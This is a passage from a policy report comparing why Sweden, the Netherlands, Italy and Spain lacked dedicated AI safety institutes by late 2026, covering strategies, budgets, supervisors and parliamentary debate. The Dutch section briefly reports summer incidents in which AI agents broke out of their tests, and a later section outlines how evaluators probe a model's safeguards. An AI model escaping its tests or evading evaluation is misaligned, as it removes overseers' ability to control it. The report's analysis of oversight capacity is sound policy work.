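A research programme also takes time, because somebody has to invite applications, assess them and wait for the projects to report. RISE could have started sooner than a new agency because it already had staff and laboratories, but research projects don't give the state a permanent team. A developer that wants a model tested in the few weeks before release needs a team that is available then, as does a foreign institute that wants to share a finding in confidence.

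Either RISE or FOI could have housed such a team, and FOI already had staff who could work with secret material. If the government had given a unit at either body its own mandate, staff and budget for studying advanced models, Sweden would have had a dedicated institute in all but name. The objections from RISE and FOI therefore count mainly against founding a new agency, and much less against having a dedicated team. However, FOI's offer covered only AI in safety-critical activities, not frontier models in general.

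The argument about time, which RISE made in June 2025, also weakens as time passes. A small institute founded that summer would have had almost a year and a half to recruit by December 2026.

### The 2026 strategy and its action plan

The government published *Sweden's AI Strategy* in February 2026, aiming to make Sweden one of the world's top ten AI nations. According to the strategy, the commission's report was one of two documents on which the government based its work. In the accompanying *Action plan for Sweden's AI Strategy*, ministers claimed to have addressed "major parts" of the commission's proposals. Neither the strategy nor the action plan provides for an AI safety institute or explains why the government left it out.

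On security, the government wanted to use AI to monitor Swedish territory, process intelligence and fight crime, and it promised closer links between civilian and military AI research. It was also concerned about disinformation and dependence on foreign suppliers. But it wrote little about how anyone would find out what a new model can do. It mentioned verification of AI models once, in a list of things for which AI is creating demand, alongside data centres and semiconductors.

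The government addressed existential risk in one sentence, writing that concerns about AI being misused, harming working life or leading to "future existential risks need to be taken seriously". In response, it offered guidance for individuals, information about the rules and a basic understanding of how to use AI securely. The commission, by contrast, had wanted someone to study whether these concerns were justified.

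The action plan shows what the government chose to fund, although many of the sums are in separate budget documents. The table compares the plan with the commission's original requests.

| Purpose | AI Commission's proposal | Government's action plan |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for AI security | SEK 30 million a year, plus a research fund of SEK 50 million | Not included |
| AI and cybersecurity research at Cybercampus | SEK 50 million a year | An earlier grant for founding Cybercampus; no new sum |
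| Centres for leading AI research | About SEK 300 million a year for ten years | At least SEK 100 million a year for AI, within a wider programme of research clusters |
| AI workshop for the public sector | SEK 500 million | Funding for the Tax Agency and the Social Insurance Agency; sum not given |
| AI Factory, a computing centre with EU co-funding | €30 million, then €10 million a year for four years | Part of the Swedish share; sum not given |
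| Swedish language models | A committee led by a national coordinator | Funding for the National Library and the National Archives; sum not given |

The AI workshop is the shared service that KTH had called unrealistic. It will give public bodies a common, secure place to develop and test AI tools, and the government expects it to be fully operational in 2030. The AI Factory, called Mimer, is in Linköping and offers computing power to researchers and companies. RISE supported it but pointed out that Finland's equivalent was ten times larger. The National Library had to work out how public bodies could make more use of the language models it had already built, while the National Archives received money to digitise training material. These two measures are closer to what KTH had asked for than to what the commission's committee had, because KTH wanted the state to supply good Swedish text and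 leave the models to researchers and companies.

The largest sum in the plan is at least SEK 570 million in 2026 for Vinnova's advanced digitalisation programme, which includes industrial uses of AI. That would have paid the institute's running costs for nineteen years. The government also set aside SEK 25 million in 2026, nearly as much as the institute would have cost that year, to develop Polar Connect, a planned data cable through the Arctic.

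The government told FOI to adapt its organisation so that it could study and develop emerging technologies for defence and security, and analyse their consequences. This was not the task FOI had requested. It covers all such technologies and does not mention AI models in particular. It may not have been a response to the consultation, since in June 2025 FOI was already referring to its expanded duties in defence innovation. In 2026 the government also gave FRA and the Armed Forces a task on AI and cyber defence. Safety institutes study cyber attacks too, and FRA has people who understand them. But defending networks against AI-assisted attacks is different from measuring a model's capabilities, and it does not cover biological weapons or a model's behaviour when nobody is attacking.

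A planned Nordic-Baltic AI centre with a coordinating office in Stockholm could also be mistaken for a safety institute. The Nordic Council of Ministers started the initiative, and the Swedish government supports it. The centre is meant to speed up innovation, promote responsible use of AI and attract talent.

### Documented and inferred reasons

RISE and FOI opposed the institute in writing, arguing that it would take too long to build and would duplicate work that existing bodies could do. The government has not adopted either argument in the strategy or the plan, so any account of why ministers left the institute out is an inference from what they did instead.

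Cost alone is a poor explanation. The SEK 30 million was tiny compared with the other spending, and KTH put the commission's whole programme at SEK 16.7 billion over ten years. The difficulty of building something new does not explain much either, because the government was willing to wait for new institutions it wanted. It accepted that the AI workshop would take until 2030, and it planned to create a new environmental permitting agency in 2027.

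FOI's argument fits the evidence better, because the government gave almost all the work in the plan to existing agencies, including the Tax Agency, FOI, Vinnova and the National Library. This is consistent with a preference for using what was already there, but it doesn't show that ministers considered the institute and rejected it for that reason. They may have ranked it below measures that promised growth and savings in the public sector. The foreword to the strategy, signed by Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson and the minister for public administration, Erik Slottner, makes that priority plain: "Applying the brake when facing the future has never been a recipe for success."

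The government may also have thought that the AI Office made an institute unnecessary, as the commission's remark about the Office's tasks might have suggested, but the strategy gives little support for this. When the government wrote about the EU, it mostly asked for simpler rules and more realistic deadlines, and it had set up a council to keep Swedish law from exceeding the minimum EU requirements. The AI Act does not require a national institute, so a government with that approach would have had no legal reason to found one. There is also little evidence that ministers doubted the risks, since their one sentence on existential risk called for taking the concerns seriously.

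The government must review the strategy every year. The cabinet formed after the September 2026 election could use the first review to reconsider the institute, with a costed proposal and a completed consultation already available.

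## The Netherlands: existing supervisors and a cybersecurity centre

In December 2026 the Netherlands had no dedicated AI safety institute, although the cabinet had never ruled one out. By June 2026 the cabinet was studying an institute on the British model, and in September Prime Minister Rob Jetten said he wanted one. The nearest work was still done by supervisors, a cybersecurity centre and a research organisation, all of which had other jobs.

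### Ten supervisors for the AI Act

In its letter of 20 April 2026, the Dutch government proposed ten market surveillance authorities for the AI Act. Companies would mostly deal with inspectors they already knew, and the Data Protection Authority would take the areas that no existing supervisor clearly covered.

| Authority | AI systems it would supervise |
|---|---|
| Data Protection Authority | Prohibited practices, transparency duties and most high-risk uses, such as education, recruitment and biometrics |
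| Authority for Digital Infrastructure | Radio equipment; critical infrastructure, shared with the transport inspectorate |
| Human Environment and Transport Inspectorate | Pleasure craft and cableways; critical infrastructure |
| Labour Authority | Lifts, pressure equipment and machines for professional use |
| Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority | Toys, gas appliances and machines for consumers |
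| Health and Youth Care Inspectorate | Medical devices |
| Authority for the Financial Markets | Financial institutions, including manipulation of their customers |
| De Nederlandsche Bank, the central bank | Financial institutions |
| Procurator general at the Supreme Court | Systems that most courts use |
| President of the Council of State's judicial division | Systems that this division uses |

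The Data Protection Authority already had a unit that coordinates the supervision of algorithms. That unit and the Authority for Digital Infrastructure consulted the other supervisors and wrote the advice on which the cabinet based its plan. The plan gave both bodies larger roles.

The unit also reports regularly on the risks of algorithms in the Netherlands. The February 2026 edition of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) concentrated on recruitment, where employers and applicants both use AI much more than before. Its examples range from drafting job advertisements to video interviews with virtual recruiters. The government can learn a good deal from such reports about how Dutch organisations use AI, but little about whether a new model can find flaws in a bank's software.

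The Authority for Digital Infrastructure would be the contact point for the European Commission. It has the more technical background, since it already supervises the algorithms that keep telecom networks stable. It also checks how government bodies protect their networks under a cybersecurity law that took effect on 15 August 2026.

None of the ten authorities gets its new powers until both chambers of parliament pass an implementing law. The cabinet opened a draft for public comment until 1 June 2026, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet stap met toezicht op Europese AI-regels* (2026). It accepted that the law would probably miss the AI Act's deadline. It also had to find the money before it could send the bill to parliament, and in April the authorities were still working out what their new tasks would cost. With this mandatory supervision still unfunded, the government may have felt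 little urgency to fund an AI safety institute, which no law required.

### The cybersecurity centre and TNO

The National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations on threats and coordinates with foreign partners when an incident crosses borders. On AI, it mostly warns and advises. On 24 September 2026 it joined the intelligence services, the police, the prosecution service and others in warning that AI was making cyber-attacks larger and more complex and would make them more numerous (AIVD, *AI versnelt de dreiging*, 2026). They urged executives to prioritise cybersecurity.

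TNO, the national organisation for applied research, resembles RISE in Sweden and would be a natural place for a testing team. So far it has mainly supplied the government with studies. TNO (2024) is an overview of AI and cybersecurity for policymakers. Aerdts (2026), the state secretary for the digital economy and sovereignty, told parliament in April that TNO had also produced a forecast of the country's digital future at a predecessor's request. TNO (2026) is more directly relevant to the question of an institute. It covers AI safety scenarios, the rise of safety institutes, the views of the market and existing Dutch initiatives.

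There is no public evidence that any of these bodies tests frontier models. Two MPs from D66, Jetten's party, said in June 2026 that the Netherlands had no independent capacity to do so. Willemijn Aerdts did not dispute this in her reply of 31 August, *Beantwoording Kamervragen over het wereldwijd uitschakelen van Anthropic's Fable- en Mythos-modellen* (Aerdts, 2026). She pointed to work in the Netherlands and Europe to strengthen expertise on AI safety, and to the cabinet's study of an institute.

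The intelligence services may do more than they disclose. Simone Smit, head of the civilian service AIVD, said on a podcast in October that her service was investigating AI and that AI might be a threat in its own right, apart from the people who misuse it (Metro, *AIVD-baas waarschuwt voor AI als eigenstandige dreiging*, 2026).

Smit's view is a shift from December 2024, when the intelligence services and the national security coordinator concluded that autonomous AI capable of taking control from people was "for now" no threat to national security and had a very small chance of affecting it. In *Vragen van het lid Nicolaï* (2026), the senator Nicolaï quoted that assessment and asked the government whether the summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke out of their tests, had given it reason to revise the conclusion. Nicolaï also asked which authorities could detect, investigate and stop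 a system that was dangerous because of its own behaviour. The April plan gives no Dutch body the job of finding out what a general-purpose model can do.

### From an AI council to a safety institute

On 29 September 2025, Kathmann, of the alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, and fellow member of parliament Six Dijkstra submitted a motion for an independent AI council. Parliament adopted it. On 1 June 2026, Aerdts and the justice minister, David van Weel, explained what had happened to the motion, in reply to questions that members had sent in April.

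The cabinet had first considered giving the role to a council for the national digitalisation strategy, according to *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het bericht AI-model Mythos geprezen en gevreesd* (Van Weel and Aerdts, 2026). It then decided not to set up that council formally and looked for alternatives, including an independent AI safety institute modelled on Britain's. The Digitale Doetank ("digital do-tank"), a group working across ministries, was to study how to organise such an institute and finish by September 2026.

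An advisory council can tell ministers what to worry about, but unlike a safety institute, it has no laboratory or staff to examine a model before release. By this account, parliament asked for advice, and the cabinet began to consider something more ambitious, partly because its first plan had fallen through.

On 18 June Dassen, a member of parliament for the pro-European party Volt, published a policy paper on how politics should steer AI. A week later he asked for a council of ministers on AI that could act quickly. Aerdts refused in her written reply of 30 June, *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Dassen over AI* (Aerdts, 2026), because a ministerial taskforce on future prosperity already covered the subject. But she added that the cabinet was assessing how best to secure technical knowledge of AI within government, and promised to inform parliament when it had finished.

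As far as the public record shows, the cabinet had not delivered that inventory by early December 2026. The inventory may overlap with the study of an institute, since an institute is one way to keep technical people in government. But Aerdts did not connect the two in her June or August answers, and the inventory could equally lead to a training programme for civil servants.

The D66 members, Oualhadj and El Boujdaini, asked more directly whether Aerdts would found a Dutch institute to test frontier models and give it suitable powers. They also wanted a timetable before the government presented its budget in September. Aerdts replied that the advisory report was due that month, and that the cabinet would only then decide whether to set up an institute, what it would do and what powers it would need.

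Jetten went further on 17 September, when he responded favourably to a proposal from Volt. According to Nieuws.nl's *Jetten wil ook AI-veiligheidsinstituut in Nederland* (2026), he wanted the Netherlands to have an AI safety institute, as other European countries did, preferably in cooperation with France, Germany and the United Kingdom. Eight days later the cabinet formally responded to Dassen's paper in *Reactie op de initiatiefnota ‘Hoe de politiek richting moet geven aan AI’* (2026), agreeing that AI's effects on the economy and society would keep growing.

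Interest extended beyond the progressive parties. Stoffer, of the conservative Protestant SGP, had sent questions on 10 September about two news reports. In one, a researcher who was leaving Anthropic accused that company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. In the other, an Anthropic employee said there was a chance that AI would wipe out humanity. The reply, *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Stoffer over de veiligheidsrisico’s* (Aerdts, 2026), followed on 26 October.

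On 6 November the cabinet adopted a general policy on AI. It announced in Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet kiest voor AI die Nederland vooruithelpt* (2026) that it was examining the "possible establishment" of a Dutch safety institute, which could help recognise new risks in time. This was nearly the same position as on 1 June, so the advisory report was either late or had not settled the matter.

### Access to the most advanced models

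The April questions were about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced skills in finding software weaknesses. Anthropic had shared it with selected organisations, and the members asked whether governments should also have access, so that they could find and repair weaknesses before attackers found them.

Van Weel and Aerdts advised restraint for three reasons. Independent research showed that organisations often did not need a frontier model to detect weaknesses effectively, and the gap between frontier and lesser models might be smaller than news reports suggested. The developers set the terms of access, so accepting it could make the country more dependent on companies outside Europe. The government could use AI to look for weaknesses safely as long as it did not tie itself to one supplier.

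These arguments are reasonable when a model is used as a security tool, but they apply much less to testing one. An evaluator needs a model for a few weeks to measure what it can do, and the state does not have to build any service on it. Depending on the developer's goodwill is still a problem, as it is for the British institute, but losing access to a model being tested is less serious than losing a tool that protects a ministry's network.

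The first reason also depends on evidence that an institute would be well placed to provide. The ministers did not name the research they relied on. Four weeks later, Aerdts repeated that the gap might be small, but wrote that it was impossible to determine the real impact of models like Mythos because public technical details were lacking. She was sure only that such models had changed the pace of both attack and defence. With its own testers and the developer's permission, the Dutch state could have tested the models without waiting for the details to become public.

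In June, Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all users, following an American export-control order. When the D66 members asked, Aerdts confirmed that the cabinet had received no advance notice. She also acknowledged that Europe had no model of comparable quality, though she thought open models were coming close.

Aerdts expected little damage to Dutch business, partly because the restrictions had since ended and good alternatives remained. She wrote that, in the longer run, companies without frontier models might be less able to find and repair their own weaknesses. The cabinet offered to brief parliament in confidence on strategic dependence, but would not publish its analyses or write exit plans for organisations that relied on American models. The new cybersecurity law already required the organisations it covered to plan for continuity, and Aerdts argued that they knew their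 own systems best.

An institute could not have reversed an American order, but ministers still had to judge how much the country had lost. To do that, they needed to know what the withdrawn models could do that the remaining ones could not. The cabinet answered that the alternatives were good enough for now. It may well have been right, but nothing in its replies suggests that anyone in the Dutch government had tested this.

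### What the cabinet chose to fund

For most of this period the cabinet treated AI mainly as a question of economic strength and dependence on foreign suppliers. In December 2025, in reply to its foreign policy advisory council, it agreed that the EU should keep its existing digital rules and make them work while helping European industry to grow. It took the same approach in its answers of June and August 2026. Aerdts listed the government's responses to the export order as an industrial programme for digital services and AI, investment in computing, and new bodies to finance innovation.

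The largest amount is for the National Investment Institution, which would receive €3 billion to €5 billion in capital to invest in companies in AI and other fields. The cabinet was also planning a National Agency for Disruptive Innovation (NADI) to pursue technological breakthroughs, but had not yet set it up in August. Aerdts was willing to have NADI explore a programme on chips and AI infrastructure using the methods of ARPA, the American agency that backs risky research.

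The government was investing in an "AI factory" in Groningen, part of a European network that gives companies, researchers and public bodies access to powerful machines. It promised a plan in early 2027 for the country's computing needs. In March it had said that the budget had no room to commit money to an AI gigafactory, a far larger type of centre for which the EU had set aside €20 billion. When asked in June to reconsider, Aerdts said that the market should finance gigafactories entirely. She also had no money reserved for a proposed Dutch branch of ELLIS, a European network of AI research institutes.

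In the autumn, the cabinet earmarked €120 million, available from 2027, for a joint European AI project, according to IO+'s *Dutch government charts its own AI course with €120 million* (2026). This may be the Frontier AI initiative, through which France, Germany and the Commission want to create a company to build advanced European models. The Netherlands had expressed conditional interest in the initiative by August.

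Diplomacy was the other priority. The cabinet sent parliament an international AI strategy on 3 July and wanted the EU to act jointly on AI abroad. It was also working with European partners and other "middle powers" to secure access to models that Europe could not build itself. An institute could have helped with this, because a middle power with good testers would have something to offer developers in return for access. The Netherlands was also outside the international network of safety institutes.

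The only new sum that might pay for an institute is small. On 3 November the finance ministers proposed €3 million in extra AI spending for 2027, rising to €10 million a year from 2030, to win Volt's support for their tax plan. Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet trekt miljoenen uit voor politie en AI* reported that it was unclear how the government would spend the money and that the plan did not yet have a secure majority. The first year's amount would roughly match the running costs the Swedish commission had proposed, and even the full €10 million would be a fraction of the British institute's budget.

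### A decision postponed

The cabinet kept saying it would decide later whether to set up an institute, and the record does not show a decision against one. It did refuse other requests on AI, turning down a council of ministers, an emergency European summit, money for a gigafactory and, for the time being, stricter transparency duties for developers.

There are still signs of reluctance. Van Weel and Aerdts said in June, and Aerdts repeated in August, that the cabinet would take account of the bodies that already advised the government. FOI made a similar point in Sweden when it argued against a new agency. The April plan reflects the same preference for existing supervisors, though relying on them was harder to avoid because the AI Act points to the authorities that already inspect most of the products.

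Before the autumn of 2025 the cabinet was under less pressure to decide. The Netherlands had not signed the Seoul statement, so it had not promised to consider an institute, and the parliamentary requests that September were for a council. A state can go without an institute for years this way without anyone choosing to. The delay became more deliberate in 2026, once the cabinet had a study under way and members of parliament were asking for a date.

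Jetten's wish to work with France, Germany and Britain could lengthen the delay, because the Dutch would have to wait for partners whose plans were still changing, as Germany's were in September. It could also shorten the delay, because Dutch officials could begin by placing a few specialists in an existing team. Even with a shared body, the Dutch government would need people in The Hague with the clearance to receive the body's findings and the skill to understand them. Otherwise the government, which already depends on foreign companies for AI models, would also depend on foreign testers for its knowledge of them.

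## Italy and Spain: national agencies with other duties

Italy and Spain chose their AI supervisors earlier than the Netherlands did, but neither had a dedicated AI safety institute in December 2026. The Italian parliament added AI to the work of two existing agencies in September 2025. In August 2023, a few months before Britain founded its institute, the Spanish government created a new agency, AESIA, to supervise AI products. Italy's lack of an institute is harder to explain than Spain's, because the Italian government had backed the Seoul statement.

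### Italy after Seoul

On 25 September 2024, four months after the Seoul summit, Italian opposition senators Basso, Boccia and colleagues (2024) presented *Istituzione dell'Autorità nazionale per l'intelligenza artificiale e le neurotecnologie*, a bill to create a national authority on AI and neurotechnologies. The authority would have been a regulator rather than a testing laboratory.

The Democratic Party's group in the lower house, Deputati PD, made a similar case against the government's AI bill. It argued that a government agency should not be in charge of AI, whoever was prime minister, and called for a single independent authority. It described the government's division of powers as a *spezzatino*, a stew of small pieces. The government kept its agencies. The dispute was about independence from ministers, and an independent authority could just as easily have left frontier models untested.

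As of December 2026, Italy had no publicly known plan for an AI safety institute. AI4I, which calls itself Italy's national institute for AI research and technology transfer, exists to help industry use AI. At a parliamentary hearing on the AI Act, it made proposals on innovation, competitiveness and responsible adoption.

### What Law 132 gives each agency

The Italian Parliament's Law 132 of 23 September 2025, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, names two national authorities for AI. The National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) supervises AI systems and can inspect and fine companies. It is also Italy's market surveillance authority under the AI Act and the country's contact point for the EU. The Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) promotes AI and oversees the organisations that certify AI products. Its evaluation (*valutazione*) duties cover those organisations,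 not AI models.

The two agencies jointly run regulatory sandboxes. Financial supervisors keep their role for banks and insurers, and the data protection authority covers some sensitive uses, such as policing.

Article 3 of the law comes close to a safety institute's concerns. It makes cybersecurity an "essential precondition" throughout the life of AI systems and general-purpose models. It also calls for security controls that can withstand attempts to change a model's behaviour or safety settings, which is roughly what red teams try to do. But the article adds no duties for developers beyond those in the AI Act, and parliament did not ask any Italian body to check whether a model's safeguards work.

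Another article tasks ACN with using AI to strengthen the country's cyber defences, including through agreements with companies. These agreements might also bring ACN into contact with developers and let its staff learn what their models can do.

### The money attached

Parliament provided almost no money for these tasks. Article 27 requires public bodies to carry out the law with the staff and funds they already have. The only exception is €300,000 a year in 2025 and 2026 for the foreign ministry to test AI in its services to citizens and companies.

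Industria Italiana's *Arriva la legge italiana per l'IA* (2025), published two months before Italy's AI law passed, called the lack of resources the law's most serious weakness. It suggested funding AI with both civilian and military uses from part of the increase in defence spending that Italy had promised NATO.

The government kept to the same rule when it prepared the decrees implementing the law. According to a draft technical report from June 2026, published by Affaritaliani (2026), the main decree would create no new costs for public finances. However, the final decree contains a €100 million plan for education and against digital addiction, according to Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act*. The government could therefore fund AI-related purposes it cared about, presumably by moving money from elsewhere.

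### Inspectors with powers over products

Italy's Legislative Decree 179 of 7 October 2026 took effect on 23 October, as LavoriPubblici's *D.Lgs. 179/2026* (2026) reports. ACN and the sector supervisors may inspect companies remotely or in person, sometimes without notice. Fines for prohibited uses of AI can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *AI Act—Italy's Implementing Legislation*. ACN also keeps the national register of high-risk AI systems used as safety components in critical infrastructure.

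Many of the duties that ACN will enforce start later. Terris' *Competenze e governance dell'IA* (2026) points out that the EU's Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for most high-risk systems to 2 December 2027.

Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), the draft that the government sent to parliament in July, leaves the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models unchanged. It also shows that ministers were reluctant to create new institutions. They proposed reference centres at universities and research bodies to support the sandboxes, but said these would use existing staff and equipment and would not be new legal entities. They modelled the centres on civil protection, where the state relies on a standing network of scientific centres.

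An Italian university group with a standing agreement could evaluate models for ACN, much as France's INESIA relies on its member bodies. The draft would let ACN sign research and testing agreements with universities, and let academics work for the authorities for up to three years. It would not fund computing power or salaries, and it mentions product sandboxes but not tests of frontier models.

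The government wanted the decree in force quickly, so it asked parliament to begin work on the draft before ACN and AgID had given their formal opinions. The two agencies may well have helped write the text, but members of parliament had no statement from them about whether they had enough staff.

There is no public evidence that ACN or AgID tests frontier models. ACN could do so to protect national security in cyberspace without any mention in Law 132, because the law excludes that work. Even if it does, developers and foreign institutes have no named Italian team to approach.

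### AESIA: a supervisor founded before the AI Act

The Spanish government approved the statute of the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA) in Royal Decree 729/2023 of 22 August 2023, when the AI Act was still a draft and almost a year from entering into force. The government was preparing early for regulatory work, and the decree's preamble justifies the agency by citing the tasks and obligations that European AI rules would bring (Boletín Oficial del Estado, the official gazette, 2023).

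The timing also means that AESIA was not an alternative to a safety institute, because no country yet had one to copy.

AESIA was also part of an industrial programme, the section of Spain's EU-funded recovery plan meant to promote AI (ESMARTCITY, 2023). Regional policy influenced its location. In December 2022 the government chose A Coruña, in the north-western region of Galicia. ESMARTCITY (2022) reported hopes that the agency would attract skilled people, create jobs and help counter depopulation.

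AESIA's staff began working in person in February 2025, in a temporary office, about eighteen months after the cabinet approved the agency's statute. Its governing council has six ministry representatives, one AI expert and the director general (Casadomo, 2025). In August 2025, AESIA (2025) reported that it had about 30 staff.

Permanent recruitment was slower still. AESIA opened a competition for permanent posts on 25 March 2025 and was still calling candidates to interview in late May 2026 (AESIA, *Valoración definitiva de méritos fase de concurso y convocatoria de entrevistas*, 2026). It appears to have awarded the posts on 1 July (AESIA, *Resolución de la Dirección de la Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia*, 2026), which would mean one round of hiring took more than fifteen months. A regulator may be able to manage with such slow hiring, but specialists who can break a frontier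 model's safeguards usually have other offers and are unlikely to wait that long.

### AESIA's budget

AESIA's full budget is harder to establish than its outside spending. In August 2026 the cabinet allowed the agency to commit more money in future years than the usual limits permit. The table lists the planned agreements and services, with amounts in euros, from the Ministerio de Hacienda's *Autorizada la modificación de los límites de gasto* (2026).

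| Purpose | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| University chairs in AI | 425,000 | 900,000 | 675,000 |
| Management support | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 750,000 |
| Regulatory sandbox | – | 567,180 | 960,000 |
| CiTIUS, a research centre at the University of Santiago de Compostela | 63,750 | 135,000 | 101,250 |
| Testing in real environments | 63,750 | 135,000 | 101,250 |
| "AI security" | 42,500 | 90,000 | 67,500 |
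| Case-management software and auxiliary services | – | 155,000 | – |
| Total | 1,095,000 | 2,982,180 | 2,655,000 |

The "AI security" agreement is the item closest to a safety institute's work, but the finance ministry does not explain what it covers. Spanish *seguridad*, like German *Sicherheit*, can mean either safety or security, so the money could pay for research on dangerous models or for protecting AI systems against hackers. The agreement is worth €200,000 over three years, about 3 per cent of the total, and its 2027 share is less than one salary at the top of the British institute's pay scale.

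Spain has no testing team partly because the government founded AESIA for a different purpose. A lack of money alone does not explain it. AESIA's planned contracts for 2027 cost more than the €2.6 million a year that the Swedish commission wanted for its whole institute, and a sum of that size could have paid for a small group of evaluators.

### Supervising a product and evaluating a model

Suppose a company sells a telephone assistant that calls patients after an operation and alerts a nurse if something seems wrong. The assistant runs on another company's frontier model.

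A supervisor starts with the rules that apply to the assistant. Its inspectors might ask whether the seller has assessed the risks, whether a nurse can overrule the assistant, and whether the seller reported a case in which the assistant missed an infection. They mostly work from documents, complaints and visits, but may also test the product. If the seller has broken a rule, they can order changes or impose a fine, and the seller can challenge the decision in court.

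An evaluator tries to find out what a model can do. The evaluator might remove the instructions that make the model act as an assistant, ask it to write malicious software, and measure how often it succeeds with and without its safeguards. No law sets a pass mark for most of these tests. The results are somewhat uncertain, and the developer or a minister may act on them or ignore them.

Product inspections and model evaluations can each miss problems that the other would find. Every product built on a model could pass inspection even if the model had a dangerous skill that none of those products used. An evaluator could also find nothing alarming in a model that a hospital then uses unlawfully to decide which patients to treat.

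Supervisors also deal largely with products already on sale, whereas an evaluator's findings are most useful before release, while the developer can still change the model. A government could put both kinds of staff in one agency, but an agency with inspectors does not necessarily have evaluators.

In 2025 and 2026, AESIA acted as a supervisor with a strong interest in social effects. In March 2026 it signed an agreement with the Women's Institute on supervising AI systems, fundamental rights and AI literacy, published in Boletín Oficial del Estado (2026). In April it presented an "Ideas Lab" of about thirty advisers to examine AI's effects on women, minors, disinformation and work, according to the digital ministry, Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2026). These are serious subjects, but an expert panel on them would not show whether a model can help someone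 make a pathogen.

AESIA's statute may give a director room to study frontier models. FECYT (2025), a science foundation's description of an advisory placement for researchers at the agency, quotes a statutory task of setting up ways to identify trends, though the placement was about disinformation.

### When a new frontier model appears

Italy's and Spain's agencies have no right to see a frontier model before its release. Once it is on the EU market, they can use the public version, read the developer's safety report and, where their tasks require it, ask the Commission to act. Their other options differ between the two countries.

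ACN could warn Italian companies and public bodies if the model made cyber-attacks easier, and it would have staff who understood the warning. Its register should eventually show which critical infrastructure operators rely on AI as a safety component, which would help it judge who was exposed. But ACN would still depend on the developer, the AI Office or a foreign partner to learn how capable the model was.

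Law 132 makes it easier for ACN to find such a partner. With the prime minister's permission, the agency may join consortia, foundations or companies with public and private bodies from other EU states, from NATO countries, or from non-European countries with which Italy has cooperation agreements on AI. Britain is in NATO, so ACN could probably take part in a joint testing body with a British partner, though no such arrangement is publicly known.

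AgID would contribute advice to the public sector. Its most relevant work is a set of guidelines for adopting AI in public administration, issued under Resolution 17/2025, according to AgID's *Artificial Intelligence*. The guidelines might help a city council decide how to use a new model responsibly, but the council couldn't learn from them what the model was capable of.

AESIA could look at Spanish products built on the new model and help companies comply with the AI Act. Spain had already tried this in a pilot sandbox, which the digital ministry described in December 2025 (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2025). The participants, including an Airbus company and several health technology firms, studied their obligations under the Act and adapted their systems with help from expert advisers the ministry had appointed. AESIA took part, along with the data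 protection agency, the Bank of Spain and the aviation safety agency.

The exercise was useful for a supervisor, and it came early, since the Omnibus gave member states until August 2027 to have a sandbox running. But it began with companies that wanted to comply and brought their own products. A frontier developer in California would have little reason to apply, and the exercise was not designed to search for abilities that a company did not know its product had.

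The National Cryptologic Centre, which belongs to Spain's intelligence service and handles cybersecurity for the state, would be better suited to test models' hacking skills. It is not publicly known whether the centre tests frontier models, and an intelligence body might well keep such work secret. Neither Spain nor Italy was in the international network at the end of 2025, so they could follow its work only through the EU's membership or by private arrangement.

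### Which route is closer to an institute?

CFG suggested in 2024 that new institutions may offer more flexibility and speed, while adapted ones may benefit from established processes and expertise. It cited Singapore as an exception because the country had built its institute on an existing centre and had already red-teamed a frontier model.

Spain's AESIA was a new body with its own legal personality and management, yet it took eighteen months to open an office. Its separate form did not exempt it from the slow hiring of the Spanish public service. Pralle and colleagues hoped that setting up the German institute as a private company would free it from slow public-service hiring.

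Italy's approach provides more of the right expertise, because a cybersecurity agency employs people who study attacks and works with the intelligence services. But ACN would need biologists and chemists, or partners who employ them, to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. It would also need a budget for this work, since its staff must now carry out inspections as well.

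Spain could change its agency's legal duties more easily than Italy could. The cabinet approved AESIA's statute by royal decree and could amend it the same way, but Spain would then have to recruit almost all the evaluators it needed. Italy's government would mainly need to find money and name a team. Neither change looks especially difficult, and the reasons officials gave for their choices do not suggest that they had considered one.

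### The reasons officials gave

Italian ministers presented the arrangement as a way to carry out EU law and protect people. Alfredo Mantovano, undersecretary in the prime minister's office, announced the two AI decrees on 10 June 2026. He called Italy the first nation with comprehensive national AI legislation, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. *Approvato decreto sull'Intelligenza artificiale* (Briotti, 2026) also reports him saying that the decrees resulted from constant dialogue with the EU.

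The cabinet's press release from that day, in ANCE's *Consiglio dei ministri n. 177 del 10 giugno* (2026), stressed that technology must serve people and their dignity, and compared this approach with Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*. It focused on keeping machines from replacing human conscience and responsibility, which is a different question from whether people could keep control of a very capable system.

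Spanish ministers also spoke mainly of rights and regulation. Óscar López, the digital minister, said in April 2026 that Spain wanted to be at the forefront of AI regulation and to keep AI from setting civilisation back. In June the secretary of state, María González Veracruz, told AESIA's advisers that AI should combine innovation and Spanish talent with rights, trust-based competitiveness and technological sovereignty (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2026).

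None of these statements explains why neither country has a safety institute. Most likely, both governments saw AI risk as a matter of products and rights, for which the AI Act required national supervisors, and left general-purpose models to Brussels. The evidence for this is stronger in Italy, where the draft expressly keeps the AI Office's powers separate. In Spain, the evidence is mostly what AESIA does.

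### Industrial spending beside the supervisors

The recovery plan that produced AESIA also funded much of Spain's industrial work on AI. In May 2026, for example, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center signed an agreement under the country's 2024 AI strategy to develop Spanish language technology companies (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2026). The programme covered both supervision and industrial support, and AESIA listed an "ecosystem of Spanish AI companies" as one of the aims.

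The contrast is sharper in Italy, where the law that gave ACN and AgID no new money for their AI duties also authorised investment of up to €1 billion in companies working on AI, cybersecurity, quantum computing and telecoms. State-backed venture capital funds may buy stakes in small firms and in larger ones that could become "national technological champions". The money comes partly from an existing venture capital fund, which helps explain how parliament could allow it alongside a ban on new costs. The €1 billion limit covers all these industries, so AI companies may receive much less.

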